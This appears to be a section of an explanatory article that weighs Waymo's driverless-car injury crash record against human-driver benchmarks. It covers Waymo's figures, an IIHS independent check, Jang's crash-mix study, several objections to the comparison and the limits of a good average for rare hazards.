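The rule of three also applies to scenario tests. A car that passes 3,000 scenarios has a failure rate below about 1 in 1,000, but only for scenarios chosen at random from the same source. Passing scenarios from a catalogue therefore doesn't establish the same limit for real traffic.

### Waymo's injury crashes

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a company can compare its cars' injury rate with that of human drivers after far fewer miles than a comparison of deaths would need. Waymo estimates how many injury crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance. It uses police records from the same areas, gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and adds an allowance for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. The comparison covers only surface streets and counts crashes regardless of fault.

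Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes over 271.3 million miles, 82% fewer than the about 1,024 that average drivers would have had over the same distance. The table shows the main types of crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94% to 98% |
| One vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36% to 58% |
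| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90% to over 99% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63% to 92% |

These intervals are calculated from Waymo's counts, with the human figures taken as exact, so they reflect chance variation but not error from a badly chosen benchmark. The reductions for pedestrians and cyclists are the most relevant to the four hazards, but the record does not show how many of those pedestrians fell or ran after a toy.

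Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo published an earlier version of the comparison, covering the first 56.7 million miles, in a peer-reviewed journal as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). They also found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with an interval of 87% to 99%, according to ScienceBlog's *Waymo Study Shows 96% Crash Reduction at Intersections*.

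The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) did an independent check. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions in federal crash reports and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The interval around that reduction is roughly 59% to 75%, allowing only for chance variation in a count of 64. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

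*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data, so it could include other companies. Single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. So did crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, though that result was less certain. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle struck them. Abrupt braking could produce the same pattern by causing driverless cars to be hit more often. That seems unlikely to be the main reason for Waymo, because Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended its cars 40% less often than they did human-driven ones.

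### Objections to the comparison

The companies write the descriptions that Teoh and colleagues relied on. Jang had a language model read similar descriptions, including those of 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact indicated that the driverless car was the striking vehicle. The model identified it as the striking vehicle in only 7 of them. Many descriptions also left out police involvement that was recorded elsewhere in the same report. Human readers may do better than the model, but they can't consider facts that a company omitted.

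Driverless cars also often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Jang found that someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes studied and 66% of the human ones. Among driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. These figures measure how often a crash injures someone, so readers can't simply subtract the 42% from Waymo's 82%. Waymo's best reply is that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and its crashes in which any vehicle's airbags deployed were also 82% below the human benchmark.

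San Francisco has a large effect on the result because it accounts for over half of the 1,024 expected crashes. Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times its figure for Phoenix. The institute found only 35% fewer police-reportable Waymo crashes in San Francisco, though Streetsblog USA notes that inconsistent reporting may explain this. Even if the true human rate in San Francisco were half of Waymo's estimate, and the benchmark made no allowance for unreported crashes anywhere, Waymo's cars would still have about 64% fewer injury crashes.

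The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The UN draft and the British law use a careful driver as the standard, but nobody records how many miles careful drivers cover, so nobody can calculate their crash rate directly. If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes as average ones, Waymo's cars would have about a third as many as careful drivers. Comparing Waymo's cars only with newer human-driven cars seems to make little difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven vehicles and 90% lower than for the latest human-driven models.

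The comparisons are more seriously limited by the places they cover. Neither includes freeways, which account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Both therefore miss Waymo's later trouble with freeway construction zones. Waymo's comparison also leaves out snow, because the cities in it get hardly any.

The record also depends on remote assistants and on Waymo's decisions about when to keep cars off the road. The figures therefore don't show how safe the cars would be with fewer assistants, or if each assistant had to handle many more cars. This dependence doesn't make the comparison unfair, since a pedestrian benefits from the whole service.

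### What a good average can hide

Waymo's record is strong evidence that a car doesn't need to be given every hazard in advance. Nobody has a complete list of hazards, yet Waymo's cars were in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities. The record is weaker evidence that the cars generalise well, because they may have achieved a good average by meeting mostly common hazards that engineers had already provided for.

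That average can look good even if the car handles a rare hazard badly. Suppose a situation arises once every 10 million miles and the car always injures someone in it. Over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, this would cause about 27 injury crashes. Even if all 27 were added to the 183, the total would be about 79% below the human benchmark. The average also excludes near misses and violations such as illegally passing a school bus without hitting anyone.

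Waymo's average also combines many versions of its software, and an update can introduce a fault that earlier miles could not reveal. This weakens a comparison with medicine that Schneier quotes. A neurosurgeon argued for expanding driverless cars quickly, because doctors end a trial early when a treatment works overwhelmingly well. But a drug keeps the same formula after approval, while a car's software changes. Another writer replied that regulators would halt a drug trial with as many deaths as the trials of autonomous vehicles. That reply is weak because, as several of Schneier's readers pointed out, it ignores how many people would have died without the drug.

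Early crash figures from a new city can be too high or too low. The institute found 4% more Waymo crashes than human ones in Austin, but over a small number of miles. Waymo's later figures, from 21 million miles there, show 84% fewer injury crashes. A company has no such record before it starts a driverless service in a snowy city. It has to decide whether to launch from scenario tests, supervised driving and a safety case, and then watch closely for hazards that these missed.
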